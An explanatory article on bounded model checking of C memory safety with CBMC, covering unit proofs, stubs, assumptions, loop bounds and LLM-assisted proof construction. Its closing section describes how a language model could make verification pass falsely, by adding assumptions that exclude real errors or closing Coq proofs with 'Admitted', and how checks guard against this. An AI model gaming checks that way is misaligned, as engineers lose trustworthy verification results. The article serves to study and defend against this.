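# Using language models to set up bounded model checking of C memory safety, and what the checker still decides

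## Bounded model checking of C code and the choices a unit proof makes

Bounded model checking (BMC) automatically finds errors in a program or proves that it has none within stated limits. A tool translates the program into a logical formula whose solutions represent faulty executions, and a solver searches for one. CBMC is an open-source bounded model checker for C that several Linux distributions ship. Amazon Web Services (AWS), ARM and others use such checkers to show that low-level code makes no invalid memory access.

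CBMC runs without guidance, but someone must first decide which functions it analyses, how far it unrolls each loop and what it may assume about the rest of the program. Engineers record these decisions in a unit proof, usually a short C file with a few settings. The work is slow; AWS reported about one person-month for 1,500 lines of code. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in arguing for automation, and presents a system of the same name that uses a large language model to help build unit proofs.

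### Memory safety

A program is memory-safe if every access it makes falls inside an object that the program has allocated and still exists. Languages such as Java enforce this at run time, but C leaves it to the programmer. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of memory-protecting hardware, distinguishes spatial safety, which keeps a pointer within the bounds of its object, from temporal safety, which forbids using an object after its lifetime has ended. The fragment below violates each once.

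```c
char buf[16];
buf[16] = 'x';        /* spatial error: valid indices are 0 to 15 */

char *p = malloc(8);
free(p);
p[0] = 'x';           /* temporal error: the object is gone */
```

A C compiler can accept code with memory errors, and the program may appear to work. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) gives an example that reads a user's name into a 16-byte array next to one that holds a password. A name of exactly 16 characters leaves no room for the zero byte that ends a string in C, so the print statement runs past the array and prints the password too. A longer name would overwrite other data on the stack, possibly including the function's return address, which can let an attacker run code.

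Temporal errors cause damage when freed memory is reused. *PICASSO* (2026) explains that a program may free memory, keep the old pointer and later allocate the same memory for another object. An access through the old pointer then reads or corrupts the new object. Freeing the same memory twice is also a temporal error.

Memory safety errors account for up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in C and C++ codebases, according to figures collected in *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025). One such error, an out-of-bounds read, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million systems.

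### From program to formula

Model checking originally explored every reachable state of a system, but large systems had too many states to explore. Bounded model checking (BMC), which dates from 1999, searches only executions of limited length (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*). For software, the limit in practice is on loop iterations and recursive calls.

A function adapted from Kroening and colleagues, which computes an absolute value, is small enough to follow all the way through.

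```c
int absolute(int x) {
    int r = x;
    if (x < 0)
        r = -x;
    return r;
}
```

CBMC first inserts assertions, which are conditions that must hold whenever execution reaches them. With its overflow check on, it places one before the negation, requiring that `x` is not −2,147,483,648. That is the lowest 32-bit integer, and it has no positive counterpart because the highest is 2,147,483,647.

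Next it removes the loops. This function has none, but a loop `while (c) { body }` with a bound of 2 would become:

```c
if (c) {
    body
    if (c) {
        body
        /* the checker follows no execution past this point */
    }
}
```

CBMC treats recursive calls the same way. An optional check, the unwinding assertion, reports when a loop could have gone on beyond its bound.

The program now has no cycles, and CBMC can translate it into equations. It gives a variable a new name at each assignment, so that every name has a single value. For `absolute` the result is roughly this:

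```
r0 = x
r1 = -x
r2 = (if x < 0 then r1 else r0)
```

Any values that satisfy all three lines describe one run of the function. To look for a faulty run, CBMC adds the negation of the assertion: `x < 0` and `x = -2147483648`. It then rewrites everything as a formula over individual bits and passes it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. In the CBMC run that Kroening and colleagues print, the formula had 221 variables and the solver found `x = -2147483648` in about 4 milliseconds.

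The general form is the same for any program and any property:

**encoded executions ∧ ¬ property**

If the formula is satisfiable, some encoded execution violates the property. The solver's values give the inputs, and CBMC can print the steps from those inputs to the failure, which together with the inputs form a counterexample. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no encoded execution violates the property, and CBMC returns a clean verdict. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) writes the encoded executions with two subscripts, one for the bounds and one for the model of the environment, because both determine which executions the formula contains. CBMC can miss a real error if the encoding leaves out executions that the program can perform. It can also produce a counterexample that could never occur in the real program if the encoding includes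 executions that the program cannot perform.

For the program that leaks the password, CBMC with a loop bound of 20 reports that the array index can reach 16, one past the end, and its trace stops at the faulty write.

In deductive verification, the main alternative to BMC, an engineer writes specifications and loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop), and a prover uses them to show that all executions are safe, however many times the loops run. This guarantee is stronger than BMC's, but it requires specialist knowledge and a lot of manual guidance, most of which BMC doesn't need.

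### Nondeterministic values, assumptions and assertions

The checker should consider every possible input to `absolute`, which CBMC does using nondeterministic values. A function whose name starts with `nondet_`, and which has no body, may return any value of its type. CBMC leaves that value open for the solver to fill in. Diffblue's *CProver manual* warns against confusing this with picking a random value and testing it. CBMC treats memory fresh from `malloc` and local variables without an initial value in the same way. It therefore does not normally report a read of uninitialised memory as an error in itself, but it does explore what could follow from any value that memory might hold.

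Two further constructs narrow and test these values. `__CPROVER_assume(c)` discards every execution in which `c` is false at that point, and reports nothing. `assert(c)` makes any execution in which `c` is false a counterexample. The following code uses both to check `absolute`:

```c
int nondet_int(void);

void harness(void) {
    int x = nondet_int();
    __CPROVER_assume(x > -1000);
    int r = absolute(x);
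    assert(r >= 0);
}
```

The assumption limits the encoded executions to those where `x > -1000`. This excludes `x = -2147483648`, the value that causes the overflow, so CBMC reports no errors. That result applies only to callers that always pass a value greater than −1000. CBMC cannot check whether every caller does so, because the harness is its only information about the calling code.

An assumption affects only the checks that come after it, so moving the `assume` line below the call to `absolute` would make the checker report the overflow again. If no value can satisfy an assumption, no execution continues past it, so every later assertion passes. Diffblue's *CProver manual* makes the user responsible for preventing this.

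### The checks CBMC inserts

An engineer does not need to write assertions for memory safety, because CBMC generates them from the code. The table gives the main families of these assertions, following the list that Amusuo and colleagues publish with AutoSOUP.

| Where CBMC inserts a check | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Pointer dereference | The pointer is not null, its object still exists, and the access ends inside that object: offset(p) + sizeof(*p) ≤ object_size(p) |
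| Array index | 0 ≤ i < length of the array |
| Copying with `memcpy` | The program may read n bytes at the source and write n bytes at the destination, and the two regions do not overlap |
| `free` | The pointer is null, or it points to the start of a heap object that the program has not yet freed |
| Pointer arithmetic and comparison | The result stays within the object; pointers in an ordering comparison refer to the same object |
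| Integer arithmetic | No signed overflow, no division by zero, no shift by a negative or excessive distance |

The last family does not concern memory directly, but it belongs here because a length that overflows often produces a bad index or a buffer of the wrong size a few lines later.

The pointer check compares an access with the bounds of the whole object, so CBMC reports nothing when a write runs off the end of one field of a structure and lands in the next. For this reason, AutoSOUP missed two known vulnerabilities in one of its two configurations and four in the other.

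The checks CBMC runs depend on its version and settings. According to Ubuntu's *cbmc* manual page, pointer, bounds, signed-overflow, division and shift checks have been on by default since version 6.0, along with unwinding assertions. Also since that version, `malloc` may return a null pointer, as it can when a real machine runs out of memory. Memory-leak checks are still optional, and only two of the twelve CBMC projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied turn them on.

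A missing check is easy to overlook because CBMC can still report success. When Kroening and colleagues ran it on their absolute-value function without the overflow check, it generated no conditions to prove and printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The same thing happens with production code. In *A Unit Proofing Framework for Code-level Verification* (2024), Amusuo, Patil and colleagues put a known division-by-zero vulnerability back into FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The project's own unit proof for the affected function did not detect it because the proof's division check was switched off.

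### Why engineers check components alone

CBMC could analyze the whole program starting from `main`, but in practice the formula becomes too large. Each call adds another function body, and each unrolled iteration adds another copy of the loop body, so two nested loops with a bound of 20 each give 400 copies of the inner body. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

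*Property-based Code Slicing for Efficient Verification of OSEK/VDX Operating Systems* (2013) applied CBMC to the whole of Trampoline, a small operating-system kernel, on a PC with 3 GB of memory. The checker ran out of memory on a single assertion. More memory doesn't always prevent this. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo and colleagues checked components one at a time on a server with 188 GB, but memory exhaustion still kept them from detecting 10 of the 89 known defects they had put back into the code.

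The number of lines is a poor predictor of how long the checker will take. Across the 73 unit proofs in that study, program size explained about 3% of the variation in running time, while the size of the formula explained 85%. A short function with a deep loop or a complicated data structure can take far longer to check than a long one without either. It is therefore hard to judge in advance how much code the checker can handle, and people usually have to run it to find out.

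So engineers cut the program into components and check each separately with a unit proof. The median unit proof in the same study covered 185 lines of C and ran in 25 seconds. A unit proof resembles a unit test, but it covers every input its assumptions allow rather than particular inputs. Checking components separately can miss an error when a pointer becomes invalid in one component and causes the error in another.

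### The unit proof

A component in isolation lacks its surroundings. Nothing calls it, and some of the functions it calls are absent. The unit proof supplies both. It contains a harness, the function that creates the inputs and calls the component's entry point, and it can contain stubs, short replacements for functions that the engineer has left out. In *AutoSOUP*, Amusuo and colleagues describe a unit proof by the choices it encodes:

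**V = (S_c, B, E)**

S_c is the verification scope, the set of functions whose real bodies the checker analyses. These functions must connect through calls, starting at the entry point. B sets a bound for each loop in the scope. E is the environment model, which is everything the unit proof specifies about the inputs and about functions outside the scope. The task is to find a V that lets the checker finish within fixed time and memory limits and produce a result that still holds for the real program. These two requirements conflict because the simplest way to make the checker finish is to give it less to examine.

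With CBMC, the scope usually consists of the functions in the source files that the engineer compiles with the unit proof. The engineer sets loop bounds on the command line, using either one number for all loops or a separate number for each. The environment model is ordinary C code containing nondeterministic values and assumptions. A precondition is an assumption about the program's state when a function is called.

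Diffblue's *CProver manual* describes a companion tool that generates stubs automatically. By default, a generated stub does nothing except return a nondeterministic value. The tool can also make the stub overwrite the function's parameters and chosen global variables with arbitrary values, although it does not follow pointers from one structure to the next. Such a stub allows more behaviour than the real function has. For example, two identical calls may return different values.

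Engineers make these choices often, and in very little code. Kolyakov and colleagues collected 1,320 CBMC harnesses and their settings from open-source projects. Of these harnesses, 79% state at least one precondition, 69% set an explicit loop bound and 45% replace at least one function. The median harness is seven lines long across their whole collection, which also includes 685 harnesses for Rust code.

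AWS writes its unit proofs from scratch, in consultation with the code's developers. ARM derives them from existing function specifications, and Ant Group from unit tests. As Amusuo and colleagues noted in their 2025 study, none of the three has published how it chooses its bounds and models, so newcomers have little guidance to follow.

### A running example

The program below adapts and simplifies an example from AutoSOUP. It fills a buffer with one byte per record.

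```c
/* record.c */
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

size_t get_record_count(void);

uint8_t handle_record(size_t i) {
    return (uint8_t) i;
}

void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}

/* count.c */
size_t count;                   /* other code sets this */

size_t get_record_count(void) {
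    return count;
}

/* app.c */
void caller(void) {
    uint8_t buf[10];
    process_record(buf);
}
```

The entry point is `process_record`. It receives a pointer to a 10-byte buffer but not the buffer's length, and it obtains the number `n` from another function. The loop continues as long as `i` is at most `n`. Before the write to `dst[i]`, CBMC inserts assertions that `dst` points to an existing object and that position `i` lies inside it. A unit proof for this component can be as short as this:

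```c
/* proof.c */
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

void process_record(uint8_t *dst);
size_t nondet_size_t(void);

size_t get_record_count(void) {           /* stub */
    size_t n = nondet_size_t();
    __CPROVER_assume(n <= MAX_COUNT);
    return n;
}

void harness(void) {
    uint8_t *dst = malloc(10);
    __CPROVER_assume(dst != NULL);
    process_record(dst);
}
```

The engineer runs it with a command in which `MAX_COUNT` and `BOUND` stand for numbers still to be chosen:

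```
cbmc record.c proof.c --function harness \
     -DMAX_COUNT=$MAX_COUNT --unwindset process_record.0:$BOUND
```

The list of files passed to CBMC sets the scope of the analysis. CBMC receives `record.c`, so it analyses the real bodies of `process_record` and `handle_record`. It does not receive `count.c`, so it uses the stub in `proof.c` instead of the real `get_record_count`. Adding `count.c` and deleting the stub would widen the scope by one function and raise the question of what values `count` can hold.

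The loop bound is the number after `process_record.0`, which is CBMC's name for the first loop in that function.

The environment model consists of everything in `proof.c`. The harness represents the callers by passing a valid buffer of exactly 10 bytes, as the one caller in `app.c` does. The line `dst != NULL` is there because `malloc` may fail in CBMC, whereas a local array such as `buf` always exists. The original example also leaves the buffer's size nondeterministic. The stub represents the missing function and returns some number no greater than `MAX_COUNT`.

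CBMC builds its formula from these files, and the solver searches for an execution that writes to `dst[i]` with `i` at 10 or above. `MAX_COUNT` and `BOUND` determine whether the formula includes such an execution. In the real program, whether that write can happen depends on what other code stores in `count`, and CBMC isn't given that code.

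## How a choice can hide a real error or report a false one

The unit proof for `process_record` still lacks values for `MAX_COUNT` and `BOUND`, and CBMC's result depends on them. If an engineer sets `MAX_COUNT` to 9 and `BOUND` to 11, the stub returns at most 9, the loop writes to positions 0 to 9 of the 10-byte buffer, and CBMC reports no errors. If the engineer raises `MAX_COUNT` to 10, the loop can also write to `dst[10]`, and CBMC prints a counterexample. Amusuo and colleagues include this pair of stubs in the original AutoSOUP example, where the only important difference is that one uses `ret < 10` and the other uses `ret <= 10`.

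Both of CBMC's results are correct for the program that the unit proof encodes. If `count` is at most 9, every write stays inside the buffer. A mistake arises only when someone applies the result to the program that ships. If other code in that program can store a 10 in `count`, the clean result hides a real overflow. If other code never stores more than 9, the counterexample describes a run that cannot happen.

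### Three misleading results

Let R be the set of the component's executions that can occur in the real program, E the set that the unit proof encodes, and V the set of executions that violate a checked property. The engineer wants to know whether R contains a member of V, but CBMC searches E for one.

An **unsound result** is a clean verdict that someone takes to be true of the real program, even though the unit proof excluded a real violating execution. In that case, R contains a member of V but E does not. For example, the run with `MAX_COUNT` at 9 gives an unsound result if `count` can reach 10.

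A **spurious counterexample** is a member of V that is in E but not in R. CBMC has correctly found a violation in the encoded program, but the real program cannot reproduce it.

A **vacuous success** is a clean verdict that CBMC returns because no execution in E reaches the properties at all. Suppose the engineer wants the stub to return at least one record and mixes up the comparisons:

```c
__CPROVER_assume(n < 1 && n > MAX_COUNT);
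```

No number satisfies this condition, so no execution returns from the stub and the loop never starts. CBMC reports success, and would do so even if `dst` were a null pointer.

A vacuous success can be correct, since the component may well be safe, but the run provides no evidence of that. An unsound result can come even from a run that did substantial checking. With `MAX_COUNT` at 9, for example, CBMC examines ten writes and is correct about all ten.

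This difference matters because a tool can often detect a vacuous success from the unit proof alone. The CProver manual's *Modeling with Assumptions* describes an option, `--cover assume`, which tests whether any execution can reach the points just before and just after each assumption. If an execution can reach the first point but none can reach the second, the assumption has ruled out every execution that reaches it. The option would flag the faulty line above but not `n <= 9`, because many executions satisfy that assumption. To learn that 9 is too low, someone has to look at code outside the unit proof.

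People who verify hardware and software have long known about vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces an early procedure for detecting it to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely check for it after a property passes.

### Stronger assumptions hide, weaker ones invent

Take two assumptions, A and B, that an engineer could put at the same point in a harness, and let B be the stronger, so that A is true whenever B is. Let P be the property. Then:

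**E ∧ B ∧ ¬P implies E ∧ A ∧ ¬P, because B implies A.**

**So every violating execution that B allows, A allows too.**

Moving from A to B can therefore only remove violating executions. A clean verdict stays valid when the engineer strengthens the assumption, so the result for `n <= 9` also covers `n <= 5`. A counterexample stays valid when the engineer weakens the assumption, so the one with `n = 10` is still a counterexample under `n <= 1000`. Neither result is guaranteed to hold after the opposite change.

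A unit proof therefore never gives an unsound result for the properties it checks if its encoded executions include everything the real program can do. Making few assumptions helps meet this condition, but it tends to produce many spurious counterexamples, and the usual way to remove one is to add an assumption. Adding `n < 10` to the stub removes the report about `dst[10]` whether or not the overflow is real, and CBMC prints the same success message in both cases. Justifying such an assumption is therefore a separate problem for the engineer or language model.

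Likewise, raising a loop bound can only add executions, because CBMC stops following an execution at the bound, as if an assumption there required the loop to have ended. With `MAX_COUNT` and `BOUND` both set to 10, CBMC copies the loop body ten times, for positions 0 to 9, and never reaches the faulty write.

In that case the unwinding assertion fails. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) reports that AWS engineers run CBMC with this check. However, the check does not detect an assumption that is too tight. With `MAX_COUNT` at 9 and `BOUND` at 11, the unwinding assertion passes because the assumption makes the loop end early enough.

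### The direction in which each choice errs

Stubs are harder to classify than assumptions because a stub replaces several behaviours of a function at once, and it can be too permissive about one and too restrictive about another.

| Choice | Can it hide a real error? | Can it produce a false one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop bound too low | Yes | No | CBMC drops executions in which the loop runs longer |
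| Assumption too tight | Yes | No | It removes states that real callers produce |
| Assumption too loose, or missing | No | Yes | It admits states that no caller produces |
| Stub returns any value of its type | Not through the return value | Yes | The real function may return only a few of those values |
| Stub omits the callee's writes through pointers | Yes | Yes | The memory keeps whatever it held before the call |
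| Stub always returns a valid pointer | Yes | Only through the contents of the object | The caller never has to cope with a null or dangling pointer |
| Stub does not check its arguments | Yes | No | An invalid access inside the callee disappears with its body |

The simplest stub of all combines two of these rows. It returns an arbitrary value and does nothing else. Here it replaces a function that parses a packet header:

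```c
int nondet_int(void);

int read_header(size_t *len) {     /* stub */
    return nondet_int();
}

char table[4], buf[10];

void handle_packet(void) {
    size_t len = 0;
    int slot = read_header(&len);
    buf[len] = 0;                  /* real error, hidden */
    table[slot] = 1;               /* safe, but CBMC reports it */
}
```

If the real `read_header` returns a slot from 0 to 3 and stores a length of up to 64 in `len`, the write to `buf` can overflow, but the write to `table` is always safe. The stub leaves `len` at 0, so CBMC misses the overflow. The stub also lets `slot` be any integer, so CBMC reports a false error for the write to `table`.

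If the programmer had declared `len` without an initial value, omitting the write would have risked a false report instead of a missed error. CBMC would have allowed `len` to hold any value, so it would have reported an overflow even if the real function never stored a length above 9.

CBMC used to treat every function without a body this way, after printing a warning. *Proof assumptions*, a page of CBMC training material, calls the absence of side effects "a serious assumption", since almost every C function has some. It describes the treatment as a convenient model for a random number generator that returns a 64-bit integer. For functions that write through their arguments, it recommends a stub that calls `__CPROVER_havoc_object`, which fills the object behind a pointer with arbitrary data. In the example, that stub would expose the overflow in `buf`, but it would also produce a false report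 in any program whose real `read_header` keeps the length below 10. Risking a false report is usually better than hiding an error, because a spurious counterexample at least gives the engineer a trace to examine.

The same page advises asserting in a stub that its pointer arguments are not null. Amusuo and colleagues found that a FreeRTOS unit proof missed a vulnerability they had put back into the code because a stub did not check its pointer argument. One function computed an out-of-bounds pointer and passed it to another, the only function that used it. The proof replaced that second function with the stub, so CBMC reported nothing.

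A stub that always returns a valid pointer matches what most functions do most of the time and gives the solver fewer cases to consider, but it can hide many errors. Of the 83 issues that Chong and colleagues found in a C library at AWS, 57 were null-pointer dereferences, although they rated most of these as low in severity.

Some restrictive assumptions never appear in an `assume` statement. If a harness allocates a packet buffer of at most 1,024 bytes, CBMC's verdict holds only for packets up to that size. If it allocates a buffer with `malloc(b->size)`, the check relies on the `size` field always matching the memory behind the pointer, or on the pointer being null. That assumption may be unreasonable for a structure that comes from an attacker. The harness for `process_record` also contains an unstated assumption, since its 10-byte buffer excludes callers that pass a smaller one.

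### Mistakes in unit proofs that people wrote

Such errors are not rare, even in unit proofs that experts wrote and colleagues reviewed. The broadest evidence comes from Kolyakov and colleagues, whose full collection holds 2,005 unit proofs from 24 open-source projects. Half of the projects use CBMC and half use Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. Of the proofs, 63% state preconditions, 54% set loop bounds and 31.2% use stubs or other function models.

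A language model read the harnesses and flagged any specification that seemed to differ from its intended meaning. One of the researchers reviewed each case and confirmed errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects. When the researchers ran the proofs, 34 of the 35 completed successfully.

One error comes from s2n-tls, an encryption library. The assertion should check that a high byte and a low byte together make up the value at `dest`:

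```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the compiler parses the condition as `(hi << 8) | (lo == *dest)`. Whenever `hi` is not zero, `hi << 8` is not zero either, so the assertion holds whatever `*dest` contains. With `hi = 1` and `lo = 2`, the correct value is 258, but the assertion would also hold if `*dest` were 0.

Another error, from a Rust library for x86-64 hardware, looks like this when translated into C:

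```c
bool p = addr != A || addr != B;        /* A and B differ */
__CPROVER_assume(p == panic_mode);
```

The harness is used for two proofs, one for addresses on which the function should panic (Rust's term for a controlled abort) and one for ordinary addresses. No address can equal both `A` and `B`, so `p` is always true. In the proof for ordinary addresses, `panic_mode` is false, so no execution gets past the assumption and the proof passes without checking any address.

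These two mistakes differ in how much they matter for memory safety. The misplaced `|` weakens a handwritten assertion but leaves CBMC's own memory-safety checks intact. Of the 35 harnesses, 24 have errors of this general kind, and the other 11 restrict the executions wrongly or leave some assertions unreachable. A wrong restriction affects every later check, including those CBMC inserts.

The count of 35 is probably low because it covers only mistakes that a reader can spot in the text of a harness. The researchers did not test whether each bound, precondition and stub fits the surrounding program. They did measure coverage, and among 124 proofs that reached less than half of their code, they found eight in which execution ended before reaching the intended assertions.

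Hidden errors may accumulate because projects keep the proofs that pass. Of the 1,948 proofs that ran to completion in their study, none reported a property violation, and two failed only their unwinding assertions. An engineer who makes a mistake that causes false errors will notice and fix it before committing the proof, whereas a mistake that hides errors makes the proof look finished.

An earlier study of a single library supports this reading. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, took the 169 unit proofs that AWS had published for its aws-c-common library and ran them with a different bounded model checker, SeaHorn. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the proofs. In simplified form, one looked like this:

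```c
if (a < (b - 5) && a >= (b + 5))
    assert(c > 0);
```

The author had written `&&` where `||` belonged, so no execution could reach the assertion. The mistake had been in the repository for at least two years. CBMC's coverage report showed that the proof never executed the code in question, but apparently nobody noticed. Priya and colleagues point out that a coverage report has no obvious pass mark, because some lines stay uncovered for legitimate reasons. They found this error with a vacuity check that tests whether each assertion is reachable.

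Their other findings match rows of the table above closely:

- A stub for deleting an entry from a hash table did not reduce the table's count of entries. When they put the real functions back, the count could become negative. This revealed that the harness had been creating tables with more occupied slots than the count allowed, an error that the stub had covered up.
- A rule for valid byte buffers tested the buffer's length where it should have tested its capacity. It therefore accepted a null pointer together with a nonzero capacity. The error came to light only after they changed their model of `malloc` so that it could fail. AWS then reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous problems.
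- A proof about multiplication restricted one operand to 0 or the largest 64-bit integer, because the full range took too long to check. Its assertion tested by mistake whether *addition* overflows. For those two operands the assertion happens to hold. When they removed the restriction, SeaHorn found a counterexample. (Two operands of 2³² would do, since their product overflows and their sum does not.)

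The last case shows the asymmetry at work, as the weaker assumption added the violating executions that the stronger one had removed.

None of these errors concealed a known vulnerability, but similar mistakes in FreeRTOS did. Amusuo and colleagues put 11 known vulnerabilities back into its code and ran the project's own unit proofs on the affected functions. The proofs exposed five and missed six. The causes they found included the disabled division check, the stub that ignored a bad pointer and, in three cases, harnesses that modelled the input too narrowly. One of these three vulnerabilities requires a packet with a truncated header, but the harness assumed that the header was always complete.

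The remaining proof was out of date because developers had changed the function's signature without updating the harness. CBMC accepted the call to a function it could not find. It reported coverage only for reachable code, so nothing in the output showed that the proof no longer checked its target. After the researchers disclosed this, CBMC's developers turned the warning about missing functions into an error. With repaired unit proofs, CBMC exposed all 11 vulnerabilities and a new high-severity one.

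### How much careful unit proofs find, and what they cost

This could mean that engineers need a better procedure, or that unit proofs are a poor way to find memory errors. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. They wrote down a fixed procedure, followed it for 73 unit proofs, and counted how many known defects the proofs exposed.

The defects came from public vulnerability records for the embedded operating systems FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. One researcher chose 89 of them and reintroduced each by undoing its fix, usually by deleting or disabling a validation check. Other team members wrote the unit proofs and were given only the names of the affected functions. They knew that every function contained a defect, which may have made them more persistent than an ordinary engineer would be.

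The procedure begins with a harness that allocates the inputs and calls the entry point, with every loop bound set to 1. If CBMC does not finish, the engineer simplifies the component, for example by replacing a complex callee with a stub. Next, the engineer consults the coverage report and raises bounds until the proof reaches all reachable lines. Then, for each reported violation, the engineer either adds the weakest precondition or stub that removes it, or identifies it as a real defect. The proof is complete when CBMC terminates, coverage is full and no violation remains unexplained.

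Unit proofs built this way exposed 66 of the 89 defects (74%). They also found 19 previously unreported defects. The maintainers have since fixed five of these, which now have public vulnerability numbers.

The researchers found eight more defects (9%) after relaxing the limits of the proofs. Four needed a higher loop bound and one needed longer strings than the default of 20 characters. The other three needed a wider scope, because the invalid access happened in a callee in another source file. The paper's abstract attributes all eight to "increased BMC bounds", which is accurate only if scope counts as a bound.

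The four loops show a weakness in the procedure, which raised a bound only when the coverage report showed unreached lines. A loop that copies a string into a fixed buffer reaches all of its lines within an iteration or two. The overflow happens later, when the loop passes the end of the buffer. Similarly, in `process_record`, a single iteration covers the whole loop body, but the faulty write is the eleventh. Full coverage rules out the crudest vacuous successes, but a proof with full coverage can still give an unsound result.

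However, coverage would have caught some of the experts' mistakes. FreeRTOS already had unit proofs for eight of the functions in the study. In the proof for a function that handles received TCP packets, an assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value, and the proof reached only 10.76% of the code. Another proof reached 5.75%.

The remaining 15 defects went undetected. Checking ten of them exhausted the server's memory. Two others involved the library function `sprintf`, which CBMC does not support, one required a timer event, and one was in code that had changed too much since the original report. The researchers could not explain why the last one was missed.

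The procedure is fairly quick. The last 21 unit proofs, timed after the other 52 had been used to gain experience, took a median of 72 minutes to write. The mean was 87 minutes according to the paper's abstract and 82 according to its results section. Small components could still take much longer: modelling unknown variables and functions alone took more than four hours for one 412-line component.

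From these figures they estimate that an engineer could verify about 1,200 lines in a working day. They compare this with AWS's monthly figure, which comes to about 75 lines a day. The real gap is probably much smaller. The 72-minute figure excludes the work of adapting to each operating system's build process, and it comes from people who had already written dozens of such proofs. AWS's engineers also specified what the functions should compute and agreed their preconditions with the developers.

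The AWS figure comes from Chong and colleagues, who offered it as a sign of progress. A new team member had verified 1,500 lines of embedded operating-system code in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months for 700 lines of firmware. In their larger project, one engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 entry points in 24 weeks, or roughly two person-days per entry point. That time included writing patches for the 83 issues they found.

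## The language model as a function called by a fixed program

AutoSOUP uses a language model for much of the judgement that an engineer would otherwise supply, but splits the work into small tasks. An ordinary program sets the order of the tasks, passes them to the model one at a time, gets back each answer in a known form and tests it before moving on. Amusuo and colleagues call this design **LLM-as-function-call**. The program calls the model as it would a function and keeps control throughout.

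The fixed program needs a language model because C projects differ too much for fixed rules. A first harness follows a template, but compiling it requires the project's headers, include paths, macros and settings, which no general script finds reliably. Later steps involve reading unfamiliar code to work out, for example, why no execution reaches a certain line.

### The parts of one call

In each call, the program gives the model a limited task, such as getting CBMC to reach one block of code, along with context and some tools. AutoSOUP's model has a terminal in a container, where it can read source files, build logs and CBMC's reports. It also has a code navigator that looks up definitions and callers, and a validation tool that it can run on each change it tries. The model may therefore take many steps within a single call.

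The program also fixes the form of the answer, which limits what the model may change. A proposal must pass an acceptance check before it enters the unit proof. If it fails, the program keeps the existing version.

Amusuo and colleagues print one such answer, for `vDHCPProcess`, the FreeRTOS function that handles messages from DHCP (the protocol that assigns network addresses). CBMC's coverage report showed that no execution reached a block starting at line 1095. AutoSOUP prompted the model to identify the cause from three options: a loop bound that is too low, a missing compile-time setting, or a stub that leaves out something the real function writes to memory. Each cause has its own permitted repair.

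The model's answer came back in named fields. Its analysis pointed out that the block directly follows a loop, which runs while an index is below a constant. A configuration file sets that constant to 5, so the loop may need five passes before it ends, and CBMC had stopped following it sooner. The model proposed one new setting:

```
--unwindset vProcessHandleOption.1:6
```

Five of the six are for the passes through the loop, and the sixth is for the last test of the condition, which fails and ends it.

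AutoSOUP accepts a repair of this kind only if the unit proof still compiles and calls its entry point, CBMC now reaches the block, and total coverage has not fallen. If the model had proposed a bound that was still too low, the block would have stayed uncovered, and AutoSOUP would have kept the old bound and gone on to the next block.

The check tests only the effect of the setting, not the model's explanation. That is enough here because a loop bound that is higher than necessary makes verification slower but doesn't hide errors. For most other choices in a unit proof, the result can look the same whether the model's answer is good or bad.

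### The verification-oracle problem

When researchers combine language models with verifiers, the model usually proposes something and the verifier accepts or rejects it. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes this as the dominant pattern and says it works because a tool can formally validate what the model proposes.

Loop invariants are a good example. Suppose a loop `while (c) { body }` starts in a state satisfying P and should end in one satisfying Q. A verifier accepts an invariant I if it can prove three things:

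**P ⇒ I**

**{I ∧ c} body {I}**

**I ∧ ¬c ⇒ Q**

The invariant must hold when the loop starts, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply the desired result when the loop ends. An invariant that is false of the program fails one of the first two conditions, whether an expert or a model proposed it.

*SCHWARZ* (Ke, Wu and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to helper lemmas. When a solver cannot prove a fact φ from the known facts Γ, a model may suggest lemmas m₁ to mₖ. The solver must then prove φ with their help. It must also prove each lemma from Γ and the lemmas before it, so a false lemma is rejected even if it would help prove φ.

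A proof checker alone can't ensure that a model has proved the lemmas it was given. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent writes proofs for the proof assistant Coq and may try up to thirty times. A separate check rejects any attempt that drops a target lemma or closes a proof with `Admitted`, a command that makes Coq accept a lemma without proof.

In a unit proof, the language model writes part of the problem that CBMC checks. CBMC does not prove the assumptions that the model adds. A stronger assumption can only remove violations, and the assumption `false` removes all of them. Amusuo and colleagues argue that CBMC's success cannot serve as the oracle (in software testing, the means of telling whether a result is correct) for the model's choices, because an unjustified choice can itself produce that success.

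Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Agentic Model Checking* with their system, BMC-Agent. The model checker cannot distinguish a precondition that callers already guarantee from one that rules out executions those callers can produce, because its query does not include the callers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives an idea of how often this goes wrong. Its system, EVIDENT, uses the static analyser Frama-C/Eva instead of CBMC, but uses the model similarly. The model writes a harness around a warning about an Android kernel driver, and the analyser decides whether to dismiss the warning.

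One of these warnings concerns a sound driver that rejects any signed 64-bit value above 16, copies the accepted value into a 32-bit variable, and uses the copy to limit a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the test but becomes 17 when copied, so the loop writes past the end of the array. A model could reasonably restrict the input to between 0 and 16 in the harness. The analyser would then find no error, which is correct for the harness but not for the driver.

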